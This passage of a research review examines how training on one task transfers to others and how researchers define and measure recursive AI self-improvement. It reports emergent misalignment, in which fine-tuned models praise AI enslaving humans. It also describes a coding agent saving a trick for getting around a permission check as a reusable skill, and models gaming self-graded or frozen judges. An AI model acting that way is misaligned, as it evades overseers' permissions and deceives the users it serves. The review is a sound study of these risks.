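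Zhao and colleagues contrast these gains from self-set puzzles with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models that others had trained on human-chosen coding problems. This comparison overstates the advantage of their method, because four of the six began from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already tuned and that scored 37.0% in mathematics, so they had less room to improve. The two that began from the same coding variant as Zhao's model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Self-set puzzles still produced gains about four times as large as those, but on Llama-3.1-8B they added only 3.4 points.

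Training on some games can also improve performance on others. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is a version of the company's Gemini model trained to play 3D video games from the screen image with a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports a test in Minecraft, which was not among the training games. The model completed tasks of 26 of the 50 types tested, compared with two for the earlier SIMA. Gemini's general knowledge of Minecraft probably helped, but knowledge alone was not enough to play well. A Gemini model of the same size without this training succeeded at 3.2% of tasks in the games that SIMA 2 trained on.

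### New abilities or old ones drawn out

A higher mathematics score after game training may mean that the games taught some mathematics. It may also mean that the model had the mathematics already and the training made it easier to reach. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tried to separate these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

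$$1 - (1-p)^k .$$

A model that solves a problem in only 2% of attempts will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but models without this training did better when both were given enough attempts. They concluded that the training had made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, but had added no new solutions and had made some harder to find.

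Base models may perform badly partly because they don't answer in a usable way, which many kinds of training would fix. Some of the game research fits this explanation. In Liu and colleagues' tests against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice, a game outside the training set. An ordinary instruction-tuned model won 97.6% without the self-play training. Across all six test games, it averaged 57.6%, close to the 59.5% averaged by the model trained on three of them. The coding variant in *Absolute Zero* also ended at 39.1% in mathematics, only a little above Alibaba's tuned version.

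Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that rewarding a Qwen model's answers at random markedly improved its mathematics. Both game projects checked whether this effect could explain their gains. Random labels in Snake produced no significant gain, and Liu and colleagues' training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. So the effect does depend on the model learning to play, though part of what it learns may be how to use knowledge it already had.

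Later work has also weakened the strongest reading of Yue and colleagues' result. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The length and variety of training seem to matter, and Yue and colleagues studied the shorter, narrower runs that were usual in early 2025.

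Whether training creates a new ability or makes a hidden one usable matters less to someone trying to limit what a system learns than to a scientist. If practice at poker makes a model's hidden mathematical ability usable, the model becomes better at mathematics even though nobody decided to train it in mathematics.

### Lessons that stay put, and lessons that overwrite others

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) reports much less transfer than the game studies suggest. Huan and colleagues tested more than twenty open models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that had improved greatly at mathematics had gained little elsewhere, and some had got worse. To find out why, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics in two ways. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while the copy trained to imitate written solutions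 often lost general abilities, and its internal representations changed much more.

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to a number and then to add two, and it lost most of what it had learned first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation. They found that a model forgets more when training shifts its output probabilities further on the new task. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so the model tends to stay close to where it started, whereas imitation pulls it toward answers from another source. The Snake results show the same contrast, since imitation of the game data lowered the model's scores by 9.7 points in mathematics and 12.7 in geometry.

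A model can still lose other skills after reinforcement learning. SIMA 2's developers mixed Gemini's original training data into the gameplay data to protect its other skills, but after the imitation stage the model still scored 4.0% lower than the original Gemini in coding, 25.5% lower in competition mathematics and 16.3% lower in graduate-level science. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the loss in mathematics had shrunk to 15.4%, but the losses in coding and science had grown to 8.4% and 19.5%. SIMA Team describes these regressions as minor. They are small compared with the gain in gameplay, but a 19.5% loss in science is substantial.

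Some apparent forgetting is probably an artefact of testing. Xie and colleagues report that MM-Eureka, a model trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, scored 3.8% on one geometry test, compared with 45.6% for the model it started from. On another geometry test, it beat that starting model by 9 points. Training is unlikely to have made it both worse and better at geometry, so it more likely answered the first test in a form that the marking program could not read.

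Forgetting is an unintended side effect of training, as helpful transfer is, although it may reassure someone who wants specialised systems because a model that loses its other skills becomes more specialised. If training affected only the intended task, the model's scores on other tasks would not change.

### Bad code and bad character

Training a model on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they gave the finished model further training on a small set of examples. The 6,000 examples were requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. Its answers to harmless questions also included claims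 that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and violent advice. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate reached about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

Betley and colleagues ran several comparisons to find out why training a model on insecure code made it behave badly outside programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests, or training it on the same insecure code when the user had asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. Because of that last result, the code itself cannot be the whole explanation. They hypothesize that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers. Slipping flaws into a trusting user's work is a kind of bad behavior that applies well beyond programming.

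Others soon reproduced the effect, which they call emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes it in three families of models, some as small as half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also produced it in reasoning models through reinforcement learning. So although reinforcement learning is the method that best protects general abilities, it does not keep this kind of learning confined to the trained task.

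Several papers from 2026 make the effect look less uniform and less mysterious. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces it but finds that it depends on seemingly minor features of the training data. For example, a difference in answer length explained most of a misaligned model's apparent rapid recovery after training on a handful of good examples. When answer lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

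Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, could predict where the bad behaviour would appear. Before fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal activity on the training examples and on 822 other prompts, and measured each prompt's distance from the average training example. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. It was close to zero for models without the fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also predicted the unevenness of the bad behaviour from activity recorded before fine-tuning.

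Similarity between tasks can be measured from the model itself instead of from a person's categories. For each fine-tuned model, Li and colleagues found the direction in its internal activity that goes with misaligned answers, then compared these directions on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In a Qwen model, the direction learned from bad medical advice scored 0.80 against one learned from statements of eccentric taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but only 0.46 against one learned from the same medical advice written as computer code. A person defining the task class would surely have grouped the two sets of medical advice together and left out the statements of taste. Format mattered more than subject, and converting training data from advice into code cut misalignment by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same.

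If the harmful effects of training on one task spread to others in predictable ways, developers may be able to prevent this, but attempts so far are not very encouraging. Zhang and colleagues varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn a narrow task equally well without as much broad misalignment, and found no strong example of this. Distance can help a developer choose which prompts to check, but using it requires knowing the base model and the training data, and it would have to be measured again for each new combination.

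The largest comparison so far is a benchmark called EMERGE, on which Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models, each fine-tuned separately on thirteen datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. If $r$ is how often a model shows a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ how often it does so afterwards, the shift is

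$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

the share of the possible worsening that took place. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, it ran from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Models fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers barely shifted.

The results at both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 points of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method had only a limited effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of the model's unusual design, which may be why it appeared to learn only its narrow tasks. In 48 of the model's 64 layers, the method did not change the parts that combine information across the text.

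To measure only transfer, the researchers excluded test questions from the same domain as the training data, so they had to define the domains. They used a fixed list of fifteen subjects, had GPT-5 assign each question to a subject, and checked the assignments by hand. This procedure is sensible, but a different list would have kept a different set of questions.

### How narrow a lesson looks

Suppose, to take an invented example, that training raises a model's score on its target task by 12 points, and its scores on three other tests by 6, 3 and 0. One can describe how widely the lesson spread by dividing the average gain on the other tests by the gain on the target:

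$$\frac{(6 + 3 + 0)/3}{12} = 0.25$$

The average off-target gain is 3 points, a quarter of the on-target gain. If the tester drops the last test, the average rises to 4.5 points and the ratio to 0.375, so the training looks 50% broader. If the tester instead adds a fourth test on which the score falls by 9 points, the average is 0 and the training looks perfectly narrow, even though it changed three of the four off-target scores.

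In real results, too, the ratio depends on which tests are included. Xie and colleagues' training on both games raised accuracy at Rotation by 24.5 points. It also raised scores by 2.9 points in mathematics, 12.3 in geometry, 26.8 on CLEVR+ and 2.0 on college-level questions. Dividing the average of these four gains by the gain at Rotation gives a ratio of 0.45, which falls to 0.23 without CLEVR+. Huan and colleagues use a similar index that measures gains relative to each starting score, and it also depends on the choice of tests.

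A single test of transfer can mislead because the result may depend on the opponent. Liu and colleagues' negotiation specialist, which had never practised Pig Dice, won 1.1% of its Pig Dice games against the specialists in the other two games and 98.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Taken alone, the first result would suggest that negotiation training hardly carried over to dice, and the second that it carried over almost perfectly.

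Domingues and colleagues found a similar problem in the standard test for emergent misalignment, a set of eight questions from Betley and colleagues' original work. After fine-tuning on insecure code, their eight open models scored an average of 0.00 on those questions but shifted by 0.18 toward discrimination on the larger benchmark. The short test is a fair guide to the overall size of the effect (its correlation with the full benchmark is 0.84), but a tester who relied on it would have concluded that these models were unaffected.

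A developer who wants to call a system task-specific has some freedom to choose tests that support that label. Even honest testers can miss transfers, because they can check only the ones they think of. Fodor's analogies were valuable because hardly anyone had thought of them. Anyone worried that training in accountancy has made a model better at AI research has to at least test it on AI research.

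### Transfer and the ability to improve

Restricting the tasks a model is trained on only weakly limits its abilities, because learning one task can improve performance on others. A developer who trains a model only on games or accountancy may still make it better at mathematics and programming, and so at part of the work of building AI.

Recursive self-improvement also requires a system to get better at improving, and none of the experiments shows this. *SPIRAL* used a training algorithm that people wrote and that did not change during a run. The model finished 10.5 points better on the eight tests, but the paper did not test whether it would learn the next subject any faster. A model could transfer its skills to every test and still depend on people for each later gain.

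In *Absolute Zero*, the coding variant of Qwen2.5-7B started 3.6 points behind the ordinary version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead after the same kind of self-play, so earlier training in code seems to have helped the model gain more from later training. Larger coding models also gained more than smaller ones. However, Liu and colleagues' better-trained models gained less from games than their base models did, as would be expected if they had less untapped ability left. Alibaba's engineers had given the coding variant its earlier training in code, and the self-play consisted of setting and solving programming puzzles, so the extra gain may only reflect a good match between that model and that form of practice.

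## Proposed tests for where self-improvement begins

Learning one subject can improve a general-purpose model's ability in others, so limiting it to a list of permitted subjects won't prevent self-improvement. Researchers who classify self-improving systems mostly ignore the subject and look at the change itself. They test how long the change lasts, which part of the system it affects, who sets the standard of success, and who decides what to learn. Each of these four tests works on the examples its proponents chose, but all four are hard to apply to general-purpose models, mostly because these models use one set of weights for several jobs.

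### Whether the change lasts

Under the persistence test, a change counts as self-improvement only if it outlasts the task in which the system made it. Chen, Wang and Qu order improvements after release by how long they last. A revised draft disappears with the conversation, a temporary adjustment to the weights may last a session, and changes to the harness can build up indefinitely. The lasting change must also be part of the system. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats a saved piece of work as an improvement of the agent only if some reusable ability changed with it.

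The test clearly separates two coding agents described in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026). Both find the same trick for getting around a permission check. The first uses the trick and keeps nothing, so the result is an isolated incident. The second saves the trick as a reusable skill, earns a high score and uses it again in later work, so it has changed its own future behaviour. A successor model trained on records of that work may also pick up the habit.

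Almost all learning persists. AlphaZero, for example, retained its chess skill from game to game. Testing whether a change persists can therefore distinguish learning from temporary adjustment, but not one kind of learning from another.

Testing whether changes outlast a task also requires tasks to have ends. A chess game ends at checkmate, but an agent told to look after a company's software may never finish. If its developers treat the year's work as one task, the agent's notes are temporary working material, but if they treat each repair as a task, the same notes are lasting changes. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to declare a reset boundary and report what survives it. This makes experiments comparable, but the result still depends partly on where the boundary is drawn.

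A lasting ability to learn can also work through temporary changes. In a method called RL², a long training run puts a fast learning algorithm into a network's weights, and the network then adapts during each trial through its internal activity alone. Applying the persistence test to a single trial would reveal no lasting change, even though the network was using a learning procedure it had acquired in earlier training. In-context learning in language models raises the same difficulty.

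### Whether the change reaches the improver

The object test concerns the part of the system that changes. Liu, Feng and colleagues write one round of improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)};\, \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $X^{(k)}$ is version $k$ of the target, which is the thing being changed. $\Phi^{(k)}$ is the feedback, such as test results or a person's comments, and $\mathcal{I}^{(k)}$ is the improver. For AlphaZero, $X$ is the network, $\Phi$ comes from its games, and $\mathcal{I}$ is mostly the training algorithm. The target may also be an output, a harness, a practice environment, or the improver itself. Under the object test, recursive self-improvement begins when the improver also changes, so that $\mathcal{I}^{(k+1)}$ differs from $\mathcal{I}^{(k)}$.

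Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, proposed an early version of this distinction with three levels. *Self-modification* changes a program's code without making it better, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection. *Weak self-improvement* makes the program better but is unlikely to give it a fundamentally more capable algorithm, and its returns diminish quickly. *Recursive self-improvement* also improves the program's ability to improve itself, and could replace the original algorithm several times. Yampolskiy knew of no working program at the recursive level. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, place virtually all current language models and agents at his weak level.

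A survey of agents that work with images, *Vision in the Era of Agents* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), puts the line into symbols. At L0 an agent follows a workflow that it had before the task began. At L1 it can alter the workflow during the task, but the alteration doesn't carry over. At L2 a fixed updater $U_0$ combines the agent's state $\mathcal{A}_k$ with its experience so far, $\mathcal{E}_{\le k}$, to produce the next state:

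$$\mathcal{A}_{k+1} = U_0(\mathcal{A}_k, \mathcal{E}_{\le k})$$

At L3 the updater changes too:

$$\mathcal{A}_{k+1} = U_k(\mathcal{A}_k, \mathcal{E}_{\le k}), \qquad U_{k+1} = \Gamma(U_k, \mathcal{A}_k, \mathcal{E}_{\le k})$$

The procedure $\Gamma$, which revises the updater, may stay fixed. To reach L3, a system has to use the revised part in a later update. For example, retraining an evaluator qualifies if its new scores then guide the agent's training. Chen, Ge and colleagues place several methods labeled "recursive self-improvement" at L2 because they reuse improved harnesses or skill libraries with a fixed updater.

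Gong and colleagues distinguish three forms instead of numbered levels, and Han and colleagues have their own L0 to L3. The schemes line up roughly as follows:

| Scheme | Change ends with the task | Change lasts, improver stays the same | Improver changes | Changed improver works better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | no level | weak self-improvement | no separate level | recursive self-improvement |
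| Chen, Ge and colleagues | L1 | L2 | L3 | no separate level |
| Gong and colleagues | local improvement | persistent adaptation | recursive development | no separate level |
| Han and colleagues | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |

Two surveys published in late 2026 therefore use "L2" for opposite sides of the line where self-improvement begins. The last column shows a more serious disagreement about whether a revised improver has to be better than the old one, since a revision can also make it worse. Han and colleagues reserve their top level for a revised improver that has beaten the old one on independent tests, with the same starting point and resources (a swap test). Under the vision survey's definition, a useless revision still counts as recursive self-improvement if the system keeps and uses it.

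The test works well on an example from Luo, Bai and colleagues' *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), in which a robot arm keeps missing the same grasp. If an expert demonstrates the right recovery movement, the arm grasps better but learns the same way as before. If the system instead changes which practice attempts it collects and how it judges them, the change affects all its later learning. To call this recursive, Luo and colleagues also require that whatever the system kept from earlier repairs make its next revision better, and that the improver then help produce its own next improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) requires only that a change the system keeps affect how the next improvement comes about.

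In the robot, the controller that moves the arm and the program that plans its practice are usually separate, so an engineer can see which one changed. But Han and colleagues point out that even there, whether a component belongs to the learner or the improver depends on how it is used. A model that predicts the effects of actions is part of the learner when the robot plans with it, and part of the improver when it generates practice data. The same component can do both jobs, and in an agent built on a general-purpose model it normally does.

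### One model in two roles

Suppose an agent's improver consists of some control code $c$ and a language model with weights $\theta_k$, and suppose the same model does the agent's ordinary work. One round of training on that work is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \mathcal{I}_{c,\theta_k}\left(\theta_k;\, \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

The target is the model and all the feedback concerns ordinary work, so this looks like plain learning with a fixed improver. The next round, however, is

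$$\theta_{k+2} = \mathcal{I}_{c,\theta_{k+1}}\left(\theta_{k+1};\, \Phi^{(k+1)}\right)$$

The improver has changed from $\mathcal{I}_{c,\theta_k}$ to $\mathcal{I}_{c,\theta_{k+1}}$, even though nobody edited it or gave it feedback, because it runs on the weights that the training altered.

The changed improver need not be a better one. Let $r(\theta)$ be the model's skill at producing improvements. For a small change in the weights $\Delta\theta$, the change in this skill is approximately

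$$\Delta r \approx \nabla r(\theta) \cdot \Delta\theta$$

If ordinary practice and the work of improvement use the weights in similar ways, the product is positive and the improver gets better. If they conflict, the product is negative and the improver gets worse, as in catastrophic forgetting. The improver's skill stays exactly the same only if training moves the weights in a direction that doesn't affect that skill, and nothing in an ordinary training run ensures this. Developers can ensure it by keeping the improver in a separate program with its own frozen model, but they then lose the benefit of using their best model to develop the next one.

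The size of the effect depends on the task. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that *Darwin Gödel Machine* relies on its agent's task and its self-modification both being coding. If the task were writing poetry, getting better at it would not necessarily help the agent modify its own code. They want self-improvement to work in any field, so they regard this dependence as a defect and address it by letting the agent edit the procedure that generates its improvements. Someone who wants learning *without* self-improvement has the opposite problem. A poetry model may be fairly safe from the effect, but it is likely to be strongest for the tasks companies most want to train their models on, such as programming and mathematics.

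*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that is both the target and the improver. The model, which has 27 billion parameters, searched for an edit to its own weights and tested its attempts on practice problems. On 39 problems from the set used in the search, the edited model averaged 29.6%, compared with 22.4% for the original, and did better on 12 problems and worse on two. These figures may overstate the benefit of the edit because the problems were not new to the search. Part of the gain seems to come from breaking out of loops, since the edited model could stop and answer correctly on some problems where the original kept repeating itself. The edited model would use its new weights to search for any further edit, so the improver has changed, but learning to stop in time may have little to do with finding good edits.

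The object test has problems whether it counts only changes aimed at the improver or every change that reaches it. If it counts only changes aimed at the improver, an AI company could train its model on debugging all year, use every version to help build the next, and never meet the condition. If it counts every change that reaches the improver, all training of a model that helps with AI development would count, including training in French. The result would also depend on who used the model. The same weights can be a product at a bank and part of the improver at an AI company, so a model could cross the line without changing.

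Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) prove in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that scores alone cannot show whether a system's improver affects the outcome when the rest of the system's state completely determines that improver, $I_t = \phi(S_t)$. This would be the case if the improver and the rest of the system ran on the same weights. The record of such a system's rounds and gains, however long, is equally compatible with an improver that matters and one that has no effect. An investigator needs something more, such as a swap test or a justified assumption about how the system works. The proof does not apply where chance or different histories produce different improvers for the same state, so real systems may be somewhat easier to study.

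### A toy model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Skill starts at 1. In each round a system gains 0.10 from practice, plus a fraction $\lambda$ of all the skill it has gained so far, because the skill it practises also makes it a better improver:

$$s_{n+1} = s_n + 0.10 + \lambda(s_n - 1)$$

When $\lambda$ is 0, the improver gets nothing from the practice and the system is an ordinary learner.

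| Skill after | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 rounds | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| 5 rounds | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| 10 rounds | 2.00 | 2.59 | 5.26 |

After one round the three systems are identical, because none had an earlier gain to build on. After two rounds they differ by at most 0.03, a gap that benchmark noise could easily hide. By the tenth round one system is about two and a half times as skilled as another. An early inspection would have shown three systems learning the same task at nearly the same speed.

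The model also has no natural threshold between ordinary learning and self-improvement. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the system reaches 2.05 after ten rounds, which is ordinary learning for practical purposes, but the process is the same as at 0.3. A rule that allowed only $\lambda = 0$ would forbid almost any overlap between an AI model's tasks and its development. Allowing some overlap would require setting a numerical limit and measuring $\lambda$.

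Above all, the model leaves out diminishing returns. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is then applied to itself. It might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. Suppose that in the toy model the same effort yields 20% less in each round than in the one before. The system with $\lambda = 0.3$ then reaches only about 1.81 after ten rounds, less than the ordinary learner in the table. Its gains rise slightly in the second round and shrink after that. Although its progress slows, the system is still recursive by most of the definitions above, because it keeps getting better at improving.

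Experience so far resembles this version more than the explosive one. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, most self-improvement loops level off quickly, and Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own draft, does so within a few rounds. This evidence comes from loops researchers have built, many of which left the model's weights unchanged, and it may not apply to laboratories that train a new model every few months.

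The toy model also keeps $\lambda$ constant, though it could rise with experience or turn negative, and ignores the resources each round uses. It represents skill as a single number. Yampolskiy notes that this works for software with one job but not for general-purpose software, where a gain in one area may come with a loss in another. It may then be unclear whether the new version is an improvement.

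### Who sets the standard

If the improver is hard to isolate, it may be easier to look at what judges its results. Chen, Wang and Qu's survey bases its central division on this. *Bounded self-refinement* improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. They describe it as convergent, meaning that it settles toward a limit, and outsiders can measure its progress. *Open-ended recursive self-improvement* changes the system together with the criteria or machinery of improvement, and nothing external stays fixed. "Open-ended" here refers to the lack of a fixed external standard, so a system with an unlimited range of tasks could still be bounded in their sense.

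AlphaZero is clearly bounded, since it cannot change the rules of chess. A model that learns to prove theorems with a proof checker is also bounded, because the checker will reject a false proof however capable the model becomes. Models that grade their own answers and then train on those grades are not bounded in this way. Chen, Wang and Qu report that such systems tend to reward their own most confident mistakes. The evaluator test is also practical, because an inspector can often find out what produces the scores without understanding how the system produces its changes.

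Nearly all current research is permitted under this test. Chen, Wang and Qu classified almost all the papers they surveyed as bounded. Even the agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which rewrites its own code, is evaluated on external coding benchmarks.

A fixed standard limits a system only as much as the tasks it covers. PostTrainBench scores agents externally, but the task it scores is improving language models. Chen, Wang and Qu describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the whole post-training process of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human intervention. It proposed changes to the data and the method, launched the training runs, and decided what to keep. Its final score on a public leaderboard was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry. This was bounded self-refinement because the leaderboard was external, but the system did much of the work that people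 have in mind when they worry about AI building AI.

The same system changed one of its own standards. It used an internal measure to pick promising candidates, but partway through the run that measure kept reaching record highs while the external score stayed flat. The system noticed this and began to count a high internal score against a candidate. Most people would call this good judgment, but under a strict reading of the test it is a step toward the forbidden kind of self-improvement, because the system altered a criterion that guided its improvement. A looser reading that considers only the outermost standard avoids this result, but it would also pass a system that had rewritten every other standard.

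Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine is still harder to classify. According to *Goedel Machines*, it may replace its utility function, which defines success, but only after proving that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. A person chooses the first utility function, but a long series of such replacements could leave the machine with a completely different one. Nobody can build such a machine in practice, because realistic systems can't prove that a change will help.

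General-purpose models also raise the problem of shared weights again. Developers often use a language model as a judge and give it a written rubric, such as "prefer accurate and helpful answers". If the judge runs on the weights being trained, each round of training may change how it applies the rubric, even though the wording stays the same. Freezing a separate copy of the judge prevents this, but a stronger model may learn to get high scores from the frozen judge without giving better answers.

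A fixed standard does not make improvement safe either. Gong and colleagues point out that an evaluator may keep selecting unsafe changes if it rewards finished tasks but overlooks permission violations. The agent that saved its permission trick as a skill could have done so under a fixed standard.

### Who chooses what to learn

Under the direction test, ordinary learning becomes self-improvement when the system takes over the decisions about its own learning. In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) borrow the term *metacognition*, thinking about one's own thinking, from psychology. They divide it into knowing one's abilities and the available ways to learn, planning what and how to learn, and evaluating whether the learning worked. They call metacognition intrinsic when the agent does this itself and extrinsic when people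 or fixed programs do it for the agent.

Two early systems show the difference. In STaR, a language model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems and trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. People chose the problems and the method, so its direction is almost entirely extrinsic. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, tracks what it can do, picks its own next task and stores each new skill as a short program, but the way it learns never changes. Liu and van der Schaar found that existing agents relied mostly on extrinsic direction. They see this as a weakness, because a fixed plan of study may stop working when the tasks change or the agent outgrows it. Someone who wanted to limit self-improvement could use the same distinction to keep agents dependent on extrinsic direction.

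Liu and van der Schaar recognise that, under their definition, it is unclear whose plan it is when a person instructs an agent to plan its own learning. They propose looking at who makes the decisions during the learning, regardless of who set it up. This works for Voyager, whose next task is a discrete choice traceable to the agent. With a general-purpose model, however, the decisions come at many levels. A manager might tell an agent to get better at the company's tax work but leave it to decide nearly everything else, including which laws to read, which past returns to practise on and what to write down.

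A person's approval may not settle who is in control either. If an agent drafts ten research proposals and a person picks one, the person is choosing among directions the agent thought of. The agent could also advise on the choice. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a test in which twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals and were generally too optimistic about whether they were sound. That is a reason to keep people choosing, but people who rely on the agent's assessment may become too optimistic as well.

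Whether a system directs its own learning also doesn't always show how dangerous it is. The model in *Absolute Zero* set its own programming puzzles, and AlphaZero generated all its own practice games, but those games could only improve AlphaZero's play. At an AI company, people can choose every research question and have agents do the work of building a more capable successor. Under the direction test, this would correctly count as people directing a tool, but the resulting model may be just as capable as one that had directed its own development.

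### Four hard cases

The tests differ most on ordinary activities that a general-purpose agent might take up at work. The table shows the results of all four tests for learning a company's codebase, writing notes on how to take notes, practising debugging, and tuning one's own prompt.

| Activity | Does the change outlast the task? | Does it reach the improver? | Does it change the standard? | Does the agent choose what to learn? |
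|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a company's codebase | Yes, if the agent keeps notes or its weights change | Usually not, unless the codebase contains the agent's own harness or training code | No, the company's tests and reviewers judge the work | Partly: staff assign the work, the agent decides what to remember |
| Writing notes on how to take notes | Yes | Yes, it changes how the agent records later lessons | Sometimes, since a note may say which notes are worth keeping | Mostly yes |
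| Practising debugging | Yes, if training changes the weights | Not by design, but it does if the same model helps to develop AI | No with fixed tests, partly if the model selects the tests | People choose debugging; in self-play, the model chooses the bugs |
| Tuning its own prompt | Yes, if it saves the new prompt | Only if the prompt also guides how the agent revises itself | Only if the prompt also says how to judge results | It depends on how much of the goal people specified |

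Learning a company's codebase is easy to classify as task-specific if the company does something unrelated to AI, such as selling insurance. If the company develops AI, the same agent, using the same learning method, would be learning how to build its successor.

Notes on note-taking meet the conditions more fully than any of the others. An agent might write, "Record the attempts that failed as well as the one that worked", and then learn more from every later task. MetaSkill-Evolve, a system in Liu, Feng and colleagues' survey, is designed to do this. It often updates its skills for particular tasks, and more slowly updates a *meta-skill* that guides how it analyses results and proposes edits. By the object test this is recursive self-improvement, but a person who buys a better notebook does something similar, so the form of a change is a poor guide to its size. The form may also be hard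 to identify, since Luo and colleagues observe that the same kind of stored memory can affect how a system repairs a program in one use and how it judges an outcome in another.

Whether changing a prompt counts as self-improvement depends on what the prompt is for. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) excludes an agent that only repeats a fixed prompt asking it to reflect. For a process to be recursive, the changes it accepts must alter either the improvement procedure or the range of changes that procedure can effectively find. An agent that rewrites "answer briefly" as "answer in two sentences" has probably done neither. Promptbreeder, by contrast, evolves both its task prompts and the prompts that tell it how to alter them. But an agent often has one long prompt that contains instructions for its work, advice on revising itself and a description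 of good results, so a single edit could change how it does its task, how it improves and how it judges results.

Of the four activities, practising debugging looks the least like self-improvement, because people choose the subject, software tests set the standard, and the training is aimed at the product. Yet it would probably help the most with building AI, since so much of that work is finding out why code has failed. The proposed tests rate it below a note about taking notes because they examine how a change comes about, while its effect on AI development depends on what the model can do afterwards and who uses it.

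Combining the tests doesn't remove the difficulty. If an activity had to meet all four conditions to count as self-improvement, a company could avoid the label by keeping one external benchmark or having a person approve the research agenda, even if its models did most of the work of building their successors. If meeting any one condition were enough, every system that retains what it has learned would count because it meets the persistence condition.

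## Measuring whether a system has become better at improving

Researchers can measure the effects of a change experimentally without first deciding whether it counts as self-improvement, as a definition would require. If a system has become better at improving, it should get more improvement from the same starting point than it used to, regardless of which part of it changed or who chose what it learned.

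Researchers rarely measure whether a system has become better at improving. Most papers on self-improving systems report that the final system scores higher than the original. That is a claim about the product, and the process that made it may not have improved. Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish five claims, one about the product and four about the process, and match each to the evidence it needs. They use *audit* to mean scoring that did not influence choices made during development.

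| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the original | An audit of both on new tasks, by a grader that doesn't share the errors of the one used in development |
| Accumulation | Gains build up from round to round | An audit after each round, on one fixed set of tasks |
| Repeatability | The process works again from the same start | Audits of at least two complete runs, with the spread between them |
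| Improver gain | A later improver beats an earlier one | A swap test: same starting system, same budget, and an audit of what each improver produces |
| Compounding | The improver gains themselves grow | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with the total cost |

An improver that never changes, such as AlphaZero's training algorithm, can produce a better product, accumulate gains and improve repeatably. A later improver can also beat an earlier one from the same starting point even if the run that produced it had stalled, so the claims can't be ordered so that each implies the ones before it.

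### Why product scores cannot settle the question

Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove three propositions about what can go wrong when people infer a better process from a better score.

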